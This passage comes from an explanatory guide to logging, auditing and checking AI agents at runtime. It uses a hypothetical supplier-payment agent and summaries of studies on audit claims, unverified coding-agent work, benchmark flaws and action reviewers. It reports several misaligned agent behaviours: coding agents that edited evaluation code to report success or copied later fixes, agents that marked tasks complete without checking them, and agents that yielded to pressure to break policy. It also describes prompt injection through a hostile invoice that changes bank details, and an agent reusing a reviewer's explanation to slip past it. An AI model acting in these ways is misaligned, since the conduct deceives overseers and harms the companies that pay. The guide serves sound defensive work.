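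Reconciliation can also succeed while money goes to a thief. If the thief uses a hostile invoice to get the agent to replace a supplier's bank details, both records will show the same wrong account for later payments. The bank has no record of the 36 changes to the supplier file, so the company needs to check them against the database's change history and the employees' approvals. If an employee also approved the false details, all the records will match, and only the supplier can reveal the mistake.

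### Six claims about agents

Companies make broad claims about their agents, for example that every action is logged or that a person approves each important step. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, but as Zhao points out, it does not specify which records would show whether a particular claim is true.

Zhao defines a claim as auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records an auditor can obtain and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The accounts-payable company might claim that "an employee approves every bank change". An auditable version would state that, for every change the agent made in the twelve weeks, the approval system holds an approval that a signed-in employee gave before the change and that names the supplier and the new account. The list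 of changes would come from the database's history.

If one of the 36 changes has no recorded approval, and the approval system's records are complete, the evidence contradicts the claim. If the records for the day of that change are missing, the auditor cannot decide whether the claim is true. The auditor should report the lost records as a separate problem, but should not report that the change was unapproved, because the employee may have approved it.

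Supporting a claim is harder than contradicting it. Imagine that the agent made exactly 36 changes, all approved, and logged them all. Now imagine that it also made a 37th without approval and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same evidence in both cases, so no way of reading it can establish that every change had approval. Hashes would not help, since they would pass in both cases. Zhao proves this in general form, assuming that the independent records are accurate, and applies the approach to six common claims:

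| Claim | Evidence it needs | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one the company documented | Records from actual runs that identify the model, tools and controls, and match the approved versions | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| The log contains every external action | Each action with its details, matched in both directions with an independent record that all such actions must reach | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
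| A person approves everything the agent sends outside | An approval on a separate authorisation server that covers the action and its details and was valid at the time | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows a stated policy | The policy version in force, checked against the records of actions and approvals | Rules that depend on meaning, such as not revealing anyone's identity |
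| The logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and hashes checked against copies held elsewhere, plus an independent record to test completeness | That the log is tamper-proof, and any event that no second record covers |
| An evaluation shows that the agent detects excessive permissions | The exact version tested, results for each data source compared with a trivial method, and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds in a new setting |

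Approvals are easy to record incorrectly. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a user clicks to confirm an email in the agent's chat window, and the agent sends a document to a press address. The firm's policy requires an approval on a separate server, but that server has no approval for this email. The click shows only that the chat software recorded a confirmation under the user's name. For the same reason, the accounts-payable agent should not itself record that an employee approved new bank details.

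Comparing a score with that of a trivial method, as in the last row, can change how impressive it looks. On Zhao's benchmark, rules for spotting excessive permissions scored 0.654 out of 1 on a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms, while flagging every agent scored 0.601. Zhao's method for auditing claims is untested. The worked case uses invented records, and no auditor has yet tried the method on known violations.

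### Unverified work in the Soei study

A complete log can also show whether the agent checked its own work. Khan and K S of Intel examined 45 sessions, containing 20,577 tool calls, that one of them had with the coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human message to the next. The agent changed code in 893 of these episodes.

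An episode counted as unverified if the agent successfully edited code but made no independent check after its last edit. Checks included formal tests, running the changed program, compiling it and opening it in a browser. The classification software labelled 224 of the 893 episodes (25.1%) unverified. The first author then inspected 30 episodes with each label and agreed with 25 of the "unverified" labels and 29 of the "verified" ones. Correcting for both kinds of error gives an estimated unverified rate of 23.4% (0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033), with a 95% confidence interval from 17.1% to 35.7%.

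About one in four episodes that changed code ended without a check. The agent also kept a to-do list. It marked 322 tasks complete after an edit, and for 186 of them (57.8%) it ran no check between the edit and marking the task complete.

The share of unverified episodes depends heavily on how verification is defined. An early version of the software missed informal checks, such as running a short script, and put the share at 42.1%. The final version counts a check whether or not it passed, so some "verified" episodes may contain failures. The developer may also have tested the code himself outside the session. All the data comes from one person using one product, and Khan and K S were building a system to address the problem they measured. The study shows that unverified work can be common, but another company could not assume the same rate for its own agent.

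The accounts-payable company could apply the same idea to its own log by counting how often the agent submits a payment and then reports success without checking with the bank whether the payment went through.

### Storage, privacy and copied secrets

Computing the hashes takes little processing time. If each payment took ten tool calls, the agent would create 4,000 log entries a day. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core in 2009.

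The storage a log needs depends on how much of each session the company keeps. Khan and K S reduced 76.1 MB of raw session records to a 15.2 MB log by leaving out messages, commands and file contents. Dai and colleagues kept the messages, and their second record needed at least 1.08 times the space of the logs it was used to check. In practice it took up 2.78 times the space, because some harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. An auditor could use the smaller kind of log to count payments or find a missing one, but not to see that an invoice contained hidden instructions.

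Fuller logs also hold more personal data. An invoice from a self-employed plumber may include his home address and bank account number. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed to test the claim, and that the company limit who can read it and how long it is kept. The company could store a hash of the account number instead of the number, and an auditor could still check whether two records match. The company would need to mix in a secret value before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash every possible account number until one matched.

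Passwords and keys can end up in logs by accident. Khan and K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 raw records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. People had typed only 44 of these records. The agent produced the rest by repeating secrets in its messages (654) and passing them into commands through the inputs to its tool calls (628). An attacker who read such a log might gain the access that the company had tried to keep from the agent.

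The best time to remove a secret is before the software writes the log entry. Khan and K S stored only approved fields and searched them for credential patterns, and the same kind of search found no credentials in the resulting log. Such a search can miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Deleting a secret from an old entry breaks a hash chain, just as a fraudulent edit would. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets a company delete whole entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others, which is also useful when a legal retention period ends. The company still has to replace any exposed credential, because somebody may have copied it before the entry was deleted.

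## Reviewing and auditing the record

The accounts-payable agent adds about 4,000 entries to its log each working day, nearly all of them routine. The log is useful only if reviewers can draw findings from it, each identifying a particular action, the requirement it broke and the evidence. "The agent changed Denby Tools' account on 14 May without an approval" is a finding because somebody can check and correct it, whereas "The agent seems careless with bank details" is too vague for that.

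*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding what a review is for before starting it. Reviewers can answer "Did any payment go to an account that no employee had approved?" by listing any such payments, but "Is the agent behaving well?" is too vague to answer from a log. The company can look for answers with fixed rules, a language model, human reviewers and independent auditors, and it will probably need all four because they miss different things.

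### Checking the log against fixed rules

A fixed rule is an ordinary program that always gives the same answer for the same entry. For the accounts-payable agent, rules could check that each payment had a valid permission, stayed under the limit and matched a purchase order. Running these checks on all 24,000 payments costs very little.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes a stricter set of checks. The authorisation for the whole task must have been valid when the task began. Every action with an outside effect must point to an earlier decision that allowed that kind of action, and a refused request must have no effect at all. In one example, an agent with permission to look up share prices tries to place an order with a broker. The system refuses and logs the refusal. If the log then contains a trade resulting from the refused request, the check fails.

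Their prototype rejected the violations they deliberately introduced, but both work for a company, AlphaBitCore, and have tested the method only on a small scale. The method keeps a misled agent within its permissions but, as they acknowledge, does not prevent prompt injection. The rule also could not check the trade if it never reached the log.

Rules also miss whatever nobody thought to prohibit. If the payment limit is £5,000 and a supplier splits a £14,700 job into three invoices of £4,900, each payment passes. Someone who thinks of split invoices can add a rule about them, but no rule can detect that a supplier has billed for work it never did.

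### What a correct outcome can hide

A review takes less work if it checks only results, such as whether the right supplier received the right amount. Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) score agents this way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of logs and collected cases from published evaluations to show what such scores leave out.

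Some agents scored higher than their abilities justified. In cyber-security challenges, agents found the answers in online blogs. Coding agents that were supposed to fix a bug looked up the later fix in the project's history, and others edited the evaluation code to report success. Scores can also be too low. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and one group of researchers improved an agent's result by 10% just by installing missing software.

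For a company that already uses an agent, the more worrying cases are those where the agent completed the task but did harm along the way, as in the Korean and Singaporean test. In one study that Kirgis and colleagues cite, web agents violated a policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. A score also doesn't show how severe a failure was. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of the code both score zero.

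The main case is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow a written policy. On average, the 13 models examined would complete 20.8% of tasks correctly five times out of five.

The logs showed that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer marked correct broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the average pass rate rose to 40.0%, which means the models had passed the flawed tasks only about 1.6% of the time. Some of this rise was inevitable, because the researchers began their search with tasks that agents almost always failed. But they also checked each task by hand, and a separate team at Amazon had reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50.

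Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 valid tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, both now old models, had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Similarly, two agents with equal payment records at the accounts-payable company might respond very differently to a supplier who insists on being paid early.

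Kirgis and colleagues agree that better benchmarks would work in theory, but argue that designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find, especially in long tasks. They also disagree with the view that "a win is a win", which treats an unexpected route to the right result as simply a sign of ability. They argue that a test is supposed to predict later behaviour, and a success that relied on a quirk of the test may not happen again. The same applies to payments. If an agent pays the right supplier under an expired approval, that payment does no damage, but the company would still want to know before the agent handles another invoice.

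The objection I'd expect an auditor to press is harder to answer.

Reviewing logs at scale requires language models, which make mistakes, so somebody has to evaluate the reviewers too. Log review also costs money that could pay for more tests. Kirgis and colleagues reply that even an imperfect review provides information that a score cannot, and that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a long task. They do not measure that difference in difficulty, but they do report how often their own model reviewers were wrong.

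### Having a model read whole sequences of actions

A language model can read a case from the first email to the final payment and judge whether the steps make sense together. It might notice that the agent refused to change a supplier's bank details, received two angry emails and then made the change. Fixed rules would probably miss this if the agent had permission for each step.

The model needs a rubric, meaning written instructions for reaching a verdict. To find agents that had given in to pressure, Kirgis and colleagues had the model identify the relevant policy, decide whether the customer had asked for something the policy forbade, and check for attempts at persuasion. It then had to determine whether the agent broke the policy and whether the pressure was the reason, so an agent that cancelled the wrong booking by mistake did not count. The model also had to cite the passages that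 supported its verdict, which lets a person check it quickly.

The reviewer needs the agent's full instructions as well as its actions, because otherwise it cannot tell whether the agent broke a rule or did what it was told. Kirgis and colleagues also advise comparing the reviewer's verdicts with human verdicts on cases that were not used to write the rubric.

In the paper's own comparison, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed 25 flawed airline tasks and 25 sound ones. GPT-5 identified 23 of the flawed tasks but also flagged 12 of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 24 and wrongly flagged nine. Models like these can narrow down what people need to read, but their verdicts need checking before they count as findings.

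A model reviewer is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because it reads the same invoices as the agent. The company can reduce this risk by using a different model from the agent's and giving it no tools, so that a successful injection could at most produce a wrong verdict.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 24 of the accounts-payable agent's 24,000 payments are faulty, or one in a thousand. A reviewer, whether a model or a set of rules, flags 90% of the faulty payments and only 1% of the sound ones. It will flag about 22 faulty payments and about 240 sound ones, so only about 8% of the roughly 260 alerts will be for faulty payments.

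In general, if p is the share of payments that are faulty, s the share of faulty payments the reviewer flags, and f the share of sound payments it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When faults are rare, the sound payments vastly outnumber the faulty ones, so even a small f produces most of the alerts. Improving f therefore helps far more than improving s:

| Reviewer | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
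|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 90% of faulty and 1% of sound payments | 22 | 240 | 8% |
| Flags every faulty payment and 1% of sound ones | 24 | 240 | 9% |
| Flags 90% of faulty and 0.1% of sound payments | 22 | 24 | 47% |
| First reviewer, plus a second check that keeps 90% of real alerts and dismisses 90% of false ones | 19 | 24 | 45% |

The second check in the last row loses two or three real cases. It works this well only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. A second check using the same model and rubric would probably repeat many of the first reviewer's false alarms.

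A supplier's claim that its reviewer is "66% precise" means little unless the supplier also states what share of the test cases were faulty. GPT-5 had 66% precision on the airline tasks, half of which were flawed. If it had the same error rates when checking payments, and one payment in a thousand was faulty, only about 0.2% of its alerts would be real.

Kirgis and colleagues advise anyone looking for rare, dangerous actions to focus on missing as few as possible, because people can check the flagged cases by hand. This is sensible for actions such as deleting a database, which are easy to recognise, but a faulty payment can look just like a sound one and so takes longer to check. If each alert took 20 minutes, the 261 alerts would take 87 hours over twelve weeks, or about four hours for each faulty payment found. That may still be worthwhile when a typical invoice is for £1,840, and it is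 much less work than reading all 24,000 payments.

The two or three faulty payments that nobody flagged are still mixed in with almost 23,740 others. A random check of 200 payments from this group would have only about a 2% chance of including a faulty one. The 36 bank changes don't need to be sampled, because an employee already reviews them all.

### Human reviewers and fatigue

People know things that the log doesn't record. An employee in accounts payable may remember that Orrin Freight stopped deliveries in March and wonder why it is still sending invoices, and she can phone the supplier to ask.

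A reviewer who sees about 11 false alarms for every real one may start to clear alerts without reading them. If she wrongly clears 30% of the real alerts, the company catches 15 of the 24 faulty payments instead of 22. The software's detection rate would still be 90%, so a report on the software alone would not reveal the problem.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests for approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They draw on earlier research in which people accepted an AI system's recommendation when checking it took more effort than relying on it. They did not measure fatigue among people who review agents, and they call for experiments that would.

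A company can measure how reliably a reviewer catches faulty payments by adding a few invented ones to the queue and counting how many she flags. It should also check how long she spends on each alert. If she clears 40 alerts in ten minutes, the record of human review is weak evidence that she examined them properly.

### What "verified" should mean

Reviewers can also fail because they depend on the agent they are checking, for example if they read only its summary or share its model, context and evidence. A fixed test can be independent of the model and still check the wrong thing.

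Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see which controls a reader could reconstruct. Forty documents clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly described the records of its actions. Only four clearly showed that whoever checked the work was independent of the agent. Two clearly described how to undo or repair an action, and one described how an affected person could challenge it.

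One person did the coding. The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so the sample does not represent agents in general. Companies may also have controls they do not publish. Still, the results suggest that buyers will rarely learn from public documents how independent a product's checks are, and will have to ask the company.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that nobody should use the word "verified" on its own. Anyone claiming verification should state who or what did the check, what evidence they had, how that evidence differed from the agent's, and what happens if the check fails. If full independence is impossible, they should also disclose what the checker and the agent have in common. For a change to a supplier's bank details, an adequate statement might be: "An employee outside accounts payable phoned the supplier on the number in the original contract. The change does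 not take effect unless she confirms it."

Different people also need different evidence about the same action. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views, all tied to one reference number so that they cannot drift apart. For a change to Harlow Paper's bank details, these might be:

| Who | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Detailed steps and errors | Every tool call, with the model and instruction versions |
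| Staff who run the agent | Current warnings and cases waiting for a person | An alert that the new account is in another country |
| Auditors | Permissions, policy versions, approvals and overrides | The rule in force and the time of the employee's approval |
| The business owner | Important actions and what can still be reversed | The old and new accounts, and whether any money has gone to the new one |
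| The supplier | The action that affects it, who is responsible and how to object | A notice of the change, with a reference number and a contact |

The notice to the supplier is itself a check. If the company sends it to the address it already had for Harlow Paper, a thief who requested the change will not receive it, and the real supplier can object.

### Periodic audit and SOC 2 reports

An internal or outside auditor tests whether the company's controls worked over a past period. Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the problem when people follow it, and it operates effectively if people followed it throughout the period.

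Suppose the company's rule is that an employee phones the supplier before approving new bank details. The design is sound if the rule requires her to use the phone number in the original contract, but not if it lets her use the one in the email that requested the change, because a thief who sent that email would answer the call. The auditor then looks for evidence of a call for each of the 36 changes in the database's own history. If three changes went through without a call while the usual approver was on holiday, the control did not operate effectively, even if all three changes were genuine.

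Software suppliers often give customers a SOC 2 report as evidence of their controls. An independent accountant writes it under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers how effectively they operated over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and describes the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

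Every SOC 2 report covers security. The supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised). In a Type 2 engagement, the auditor might pick several employees who left during the year and check that the supplier removed their access on time, or pick several software changes and look for the approvals.

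An audit of the supplier's controls does not certify the agent's judgement. The supplier may have removed access promptly and approved every software change while its agent paid invoices for work that nobody did. Processing integrity comes closest to covering judgement, but the auditor still tests the supplier's controls over processing, not whether each of the agent's choices was wise. The model behind the agent may also have changed during the audit period or since it ended.

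A customer should therefore check whether the system described in the report includes the agent, which dates and categories the report covers, and what exceptions the auditor found. The report may exclude companies that the supplier relies on, such as the one that runs the model. The auditor's conclusions may also depend on customers operating certain controls themselves, such as reviewing their own users' access. If the accounts-payable company does not operate these controls, a report with no exceptions gives it little protection.

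### Logging duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, exam marking and assessing people's creditworthiness. They also include some AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as the laws on toys and lifts.

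Three articles divide up the work:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, broadly the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep those logs as far as they are under its control. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu sets a period appropriate to the system's purpose and a minimum of six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.
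- Article 26(6) sets the same minimum, with the same exception, for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, this too covers only logs under the deployer's control.

Financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules keep the logs as part of the records those rules already require. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use may be both its provider and its deployer.

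These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

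The accounts-payable agent would almost certainly not be covered, because paying suppliers is not among the uses in Annex III and the agent is not a safety component. Under the Omnibus, a system intended solely for automation or service efficiency does not perform a safety function. The agent might well become high-risk, however, if the company had it assess the creditworthiness of self-employed tradespeople before paying them in advance.

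Six months is too short a time for the company to keep its logs. If it deleted them at that point, an auditor arriving at the end of the year would find none from the first half. Tax and accounting laws usually require companies to keep invoices and payment records for several years, and the logs show why the agent made those payments.

The Act's approach to human oversight is also a useful model for companies outside its scope. Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that an organisational chart does not prove a deployer has done this. Better evidence would be a record of who the reviewer is, what she can decide, what prompts her to step in, whom she escalates to,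 and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

### FINRA's 2026 report on agents

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, released its 2026 oversight report in December 2025, with a new section on generative AI (*GenAI*) that discusses agents. The risks FINRA lists include agents that act without human approval or exceed their authority. It also warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, and so harder to audit.

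FINRA suggests firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve people, how to track its actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used and when, and regularly checking for errors.

These are suggestions, and FINRA states that the report creates no new legal or regulatory requirements. The report also sets no retention period for agents' logs. But existing rules still apply. Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business, and the firm still has that duty when it gives the work to an agent.

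The accounts-payable agent would fall within FINRA's remit only if the company were a member firm. In that case, the agent would resemble what Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, calls a process automation agent, one of six types that FINRA has seen firms begin to explore. *Emerging Trend in GenAI* does not specifically address supplier payments, so the firm would have to work out which of its supervision and record-keeping duties applied to them.

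US Securities and Exchange Commission examiners plan to check whether firms' operations and controls match what they have told investors about AI, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. A firm that has told investors that a person reviews every payment would need records of those reviews.

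## Checking an agent while it works

An audit may find a wrong payment months after the money has gone. To prevent such a payment, the company has to check the agent's request before it reaches the bank. Continuous verification means checking an agent's identity, permissions and behaviour throughout its work, not only at login.

### Zero trust

Continuous verification comes from zero trust, an approach to computer security. Companies traditionally defended the edge of their network and gave anyone who logged in access to a wide range of systems, so an attacker who got past the edge could move from one system to another. The NIST guide *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each system and does not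 treat a request as valid merely because an earlier one was.

In this design, a policy engine decides whether to allow a request. A policy administrator sends the decision to an enforcement point in front of the system, which lets the request through or blocks it. The policy administrator can also make the enforcement point close an open connection.

The guide is less strict than its name suggests. Organisations that follow it grant access per session, and may have checked the requester only "sometime recently". Further checks during a session depend on their policy, which might require one after a set time or when behaviour looks unusual. A company could follow the guide and still let its agent make 50 payments after a single check. The accounts-payable company should check every payment, since it may not get the money back.

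The guide also predates today's agents. It covers software as well as people, but it deals mainly with who may access which system. An agent with legitimate access to the payments system can still pay the wrong account. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that whether to allow a request usually depends on its details, such as the recipient and the amount.

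### One payment through the checks

The £1,840 payment to Harlow Paper might go through these checks:

| Check | What the software compares | Fixed rule or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's credential with the company's list of agents | Fixed rule |
| Current permission | Token 5518 with its expiry time and the list of revoked tokens | Fixed rule |
| Amount and supplier | £1,840 and the account ending 4471 with the purchase order, the payment limit and the supplier file | Fixed rule, unless the invoice and the order describe the goods differently |
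| Approval | The request with the rules on when an employee must agree | Fixed rule for whether to ask, judgement for the employee's answer |
| Execution | The payment about to go to the bank with the request that passed the checks | Fixed rule |
| Result | The bank's response with the intended payment | Fixed rule for payee and amount, judgement for whether the company owed the money |

The agent should prove its identity through the connection itself. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that if the software reads the agent's name from the request, the agent in effect chooses its own identity. In their system, the platform issues a short-lived credential based on facts the agent's process cannot choose, such as where it is running and under which account.

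This payment needs no approval. If the invoice exceeded the limit, the agent would escalate it to an employee. Her approval should cover one payee, one account and one amount. Otherwise the agent could obtain approval for one payment and submit another.

A separate payment program should hold the bank credential, so that the agent cannot skip the checks. If the bank doesn't respond, the program should check whether the payment went through before trying again. Once the bank responds, the program compares the payee, account and amount in the bank's response with those in the request. By then the company may be unable to recover a wrong payment, but it can still pause the agent before the next one, which comes about 72 seconds later if the agent makes 400 payments in an eight-hour day.

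Some problems are visible only across several requests. Rose and colleagues describe a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. Each request may be within her permissions, but a check that considers her recent requests can raise an alert when she opens more than 100 in a day. The accounts-payable company could add up each week's payments to each supplier, which would reveal a job that a supplier had split into several invoices to stay under the limit. It could also pause the agent after ten requests to change bank details in one morning, because the agent normally makes three a week.

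An organisation can require a request to meet every condition, or it can allow any request whose weighted score exceeds a threshold. Rose and colleagues consider scores that include recent history more adaptable than fixed policies. For bank details, however, every condition should be compulsory, because with a score, a familiar supplier and a normal time of day might make up for a missing approval.

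### Cursor's automated action reviewer

Fixed rules cannot settle every case, because the same action may be harmless in one task and damaging in another. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, has a small language model review some of its coding agent's actions before they run. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) explains that lists of permitted commands and a sandbox cover many actions, so the model reviews only a small share. It considers what the user asked for and how much harm a mistake could do. It can also open files, because the safety of a command that runs a script depends on what the script does.

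When the reviewer blocks an action, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without interrupting the user. This should reduce the fatigue from constant approval requests. The agent might also use the explanation to get the same harmful action past the reviewer, so it would be sensible to log repeated attempts after a block.

Cursor's figures for the reviewer use different units:

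| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4% | Blocked actions, as a share of the actions the reviewer examined |
| About 7% | Chats in which the user had at least one interruption, as a share of all chats in this mode |
| Roughly 40% | Blocked actions at some of Cursor's enterprise customers before they used the reviewer |

Gomes and McPeak set the 7% beside the 40%, but one is a share of chats across all users, and the other is a share of actions at a few customers. The unit makes a large difference. If a chat had 50 actions and each had a 1% chance of interrupting the user, about 40% of chats would include an interruption. So readers can't treat the 40% as "before" and the 7% as "after" to work out how much the reviewer reduced interruptions.

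These figures also come from the vendor, and none of them measures safety. A reviewer that allowed everything would never interrupt anyone. A customer would need to know how many dangerous actions the reviewer let through and how many of its blocks were justified.

To test the reviewer, Cursor reduced about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions to 6,122 labelled examples. It added invented cases, such as an agent reading secrets or altering live data, because the worst actions are rare in normal use. The team also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they usually concluded that its instructions were unclear and tightened them.

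A reviewer that gives inconsistent verdicts shouldn't make the final decision on a payment. The accounts-payable company could let it block or escalate payments that the fixed rules allow, but not approve payments that the rules forbid.

### Two proposals for checking actions

Two papers, one by Oswal and Cadeddu and one by Rhodes and Kang, propose software that decides whether to allow each action before it takes effect and keeps a tamper-evident log of the decisions. Like Rhodes and Kang, Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that develops such software, Aurite AI.

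Oswal and Cadeddu's five "primitives" are what an organisation has to establish about an agent: that it exists, what it is, whether it may take an action, what it did, and what it is made of. Before acting, the agent sends a request to a control system, which refuses anything the customer's policy does not explicitly permit. If the policy doesn't mention the action, such as issuing a refund, the system also records the attempt so that staff can decide whether to add the action to the policy. It keeps one entry for each type of action, because an agent that repeatedly retries a refused action could otherwise fill the log. The entry omits the request's details because nobody has yet decided which of them are sensitive.

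In Rhodes and Kang's system, a gateway compares each action with the task's authorisation, which they call a "contract", and checks that the contract has not expired or been revoked. Only a separate program, the effector, has the credentials to change anything, and it must get confirmation that the action has been logged before it makes the change.

In Oswal and Cadeddu's worked example, by contrast, the control system returns its decision to the agent, which then either sends an email or does not. A company that used this arrangement would have to make sure the agent had no other way to send the email.

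| | Oswal and Cadeddu | Rhodes and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before an action | Identity, the customer's policy on the action and its details, and whether someone has stopped the agent | Whether the action is within a contract that is still valid |
| What carries out the action | The agent, in the worked example | A separate program with its own credentials |
| Evidence so far | A small number of private pilots, with no measured outcomes | Timing and simulated attacks on one machine |
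| What it cannot establish | Whether someone has altered a part of the agent | Whether the contract was well chosen |

Rhodes and Kang's prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each task, which would come to about 65 seconds over 24,000 payments. They also simulated two kinds of attack 10,000 times each. In one, a program bypassed the gateway to make changes, and in the other, someone altered the log. The prototype rejected every attack and accepted every unaltered log. As Rhodes and Kang acknowledge, the design guarantees this result, so it confirms that the mechanism works but does not measure security against a capable attacker. They did not test attacks that forge the gateway's signature.

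Oswal and Cadeddu present no such tests, but they report that a component meant to verify the log checked nothing for fifty days while its status was "ready". The status depended on the absence of errors, and a component that does nothing produces none. To guard against this, the accounts-payable company could submit a daily test payment that the system should refuse, and raise an alarm if no refusal arrives.

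Neither system can tell whether a permitted action is wise. If a thief's account is already in the supplier file, both would allow a payment to it. Rhodes and Kang accept that if a contract authorises harmful actions, the records of those actions will still be valid. Oswal and Cadeddu have a tool for examining an agent's components, but they have not yet connected it to the control system, so an agent would pass every check even if an attacker had replaced one of its components.

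These checks also have drawbacks. If the control system fails, every agent that depends on it has to stop. Oswal and Cadeddu think this is the right choice for a security control, but it means the control system must be as reliable as the most critical work it governs. They also found that connecting an agent to the system took several times as much code as running the agent without it, although other agents can reuse most of that code.

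They recommend simpler checks inside the agent's own software when its actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody outside will need proof of what it did. The accounts-payable agent has only a few kinds of action, but it pays outside suppliers and auditors need evidence of what it did, so the separate system is probably worthwhile.

### Measuring drift

The agent's behaviour may gradually change even while every payment passes its checks. The company can look for this drift by counting some feature of that behaviour each week and comparing the count with its normal level.

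Suppose the agent handles 2,000 payments a week and normally escalates 4% of them to an employee. In a typical week, the company should expect 80 escalations. If each payment is independent of the others, the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies, is

√(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 8.8

Three standard deviations above the expected count is about 106, and the count would exceed that by chance in well under 1% of weeks. A week with 120 escalations should therefore prompt a review.

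The increase does not prove harm. A large supplier may have changed the layout of its invoices, or higher prices may have pushed more of them over the payment limit. The agent may also have become more cautious. A reviewer could group the 120 cases by supplier, reason and agent version. If 40 of them came from one supplier, the cause probably lies with that supplier. If the increase began on the day someone rewrote the agent's instructions, the company should check the instructions first.

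An unusually low count also needs attention. Three standard deviations below the expected count is about 54. If a week has only 40 escalations, the agent might be paying invoices that it used to hand to employees, who could easily welcome the lighter workload.

The weekly limit often misses slow changes. If the escalation rate rose from 4% to 4.5%, the company would average 90 cases a week, and most weeks would stay below the limit of 106. Over twelve weeks, it would average 1,080 escalations instead of 960. That is above the twelve-week limit of about 1,051, so the longer count would probably reveal the change.

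Invoices from the same supplier tend to have the same faults, so real counts vary more than the formula predicts. After several months, the company can replace the formula with the variation it has seen. False alarms also add up across measures. With 20 independent measures, each with a 0.3% chance of a false alarm each week, the company would get at least one in about 6% of weeks. The method also needs fairly common events, and three bank changes a week, for example, are too few for a useful trend.

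### Changes that should trigger a repeat test

Some changes should lead to a new test before any drift appears:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model | The full set of ordinary and hostile cases |
| New instructions or a change to the harness | Cases the change affects, and cases the agent must escalate |
| A new tool, or a new description of an existing one | Whether the agent chooses the right tool and uses it correctly |
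| Wider permissions or a higher payment limit | Whether the payment system enforces the new limits |
| An update to other software the agent relies on | A short standard set of cases |
| A new kind of work, such as foreign invoices | Realistic examples of that work |
| Unexplained drift or an incident | Cases like the ones that caused concern |
| New rules or a new model for an automated reviewer | Its verdicts on cases with known answers |

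Oswal and Cadeddu explain that the model uses a tool's description to determine when to call it, so a new description can change the agent's behaviour without any change to the code. Conventional component-tracking software does not check these descriptions.

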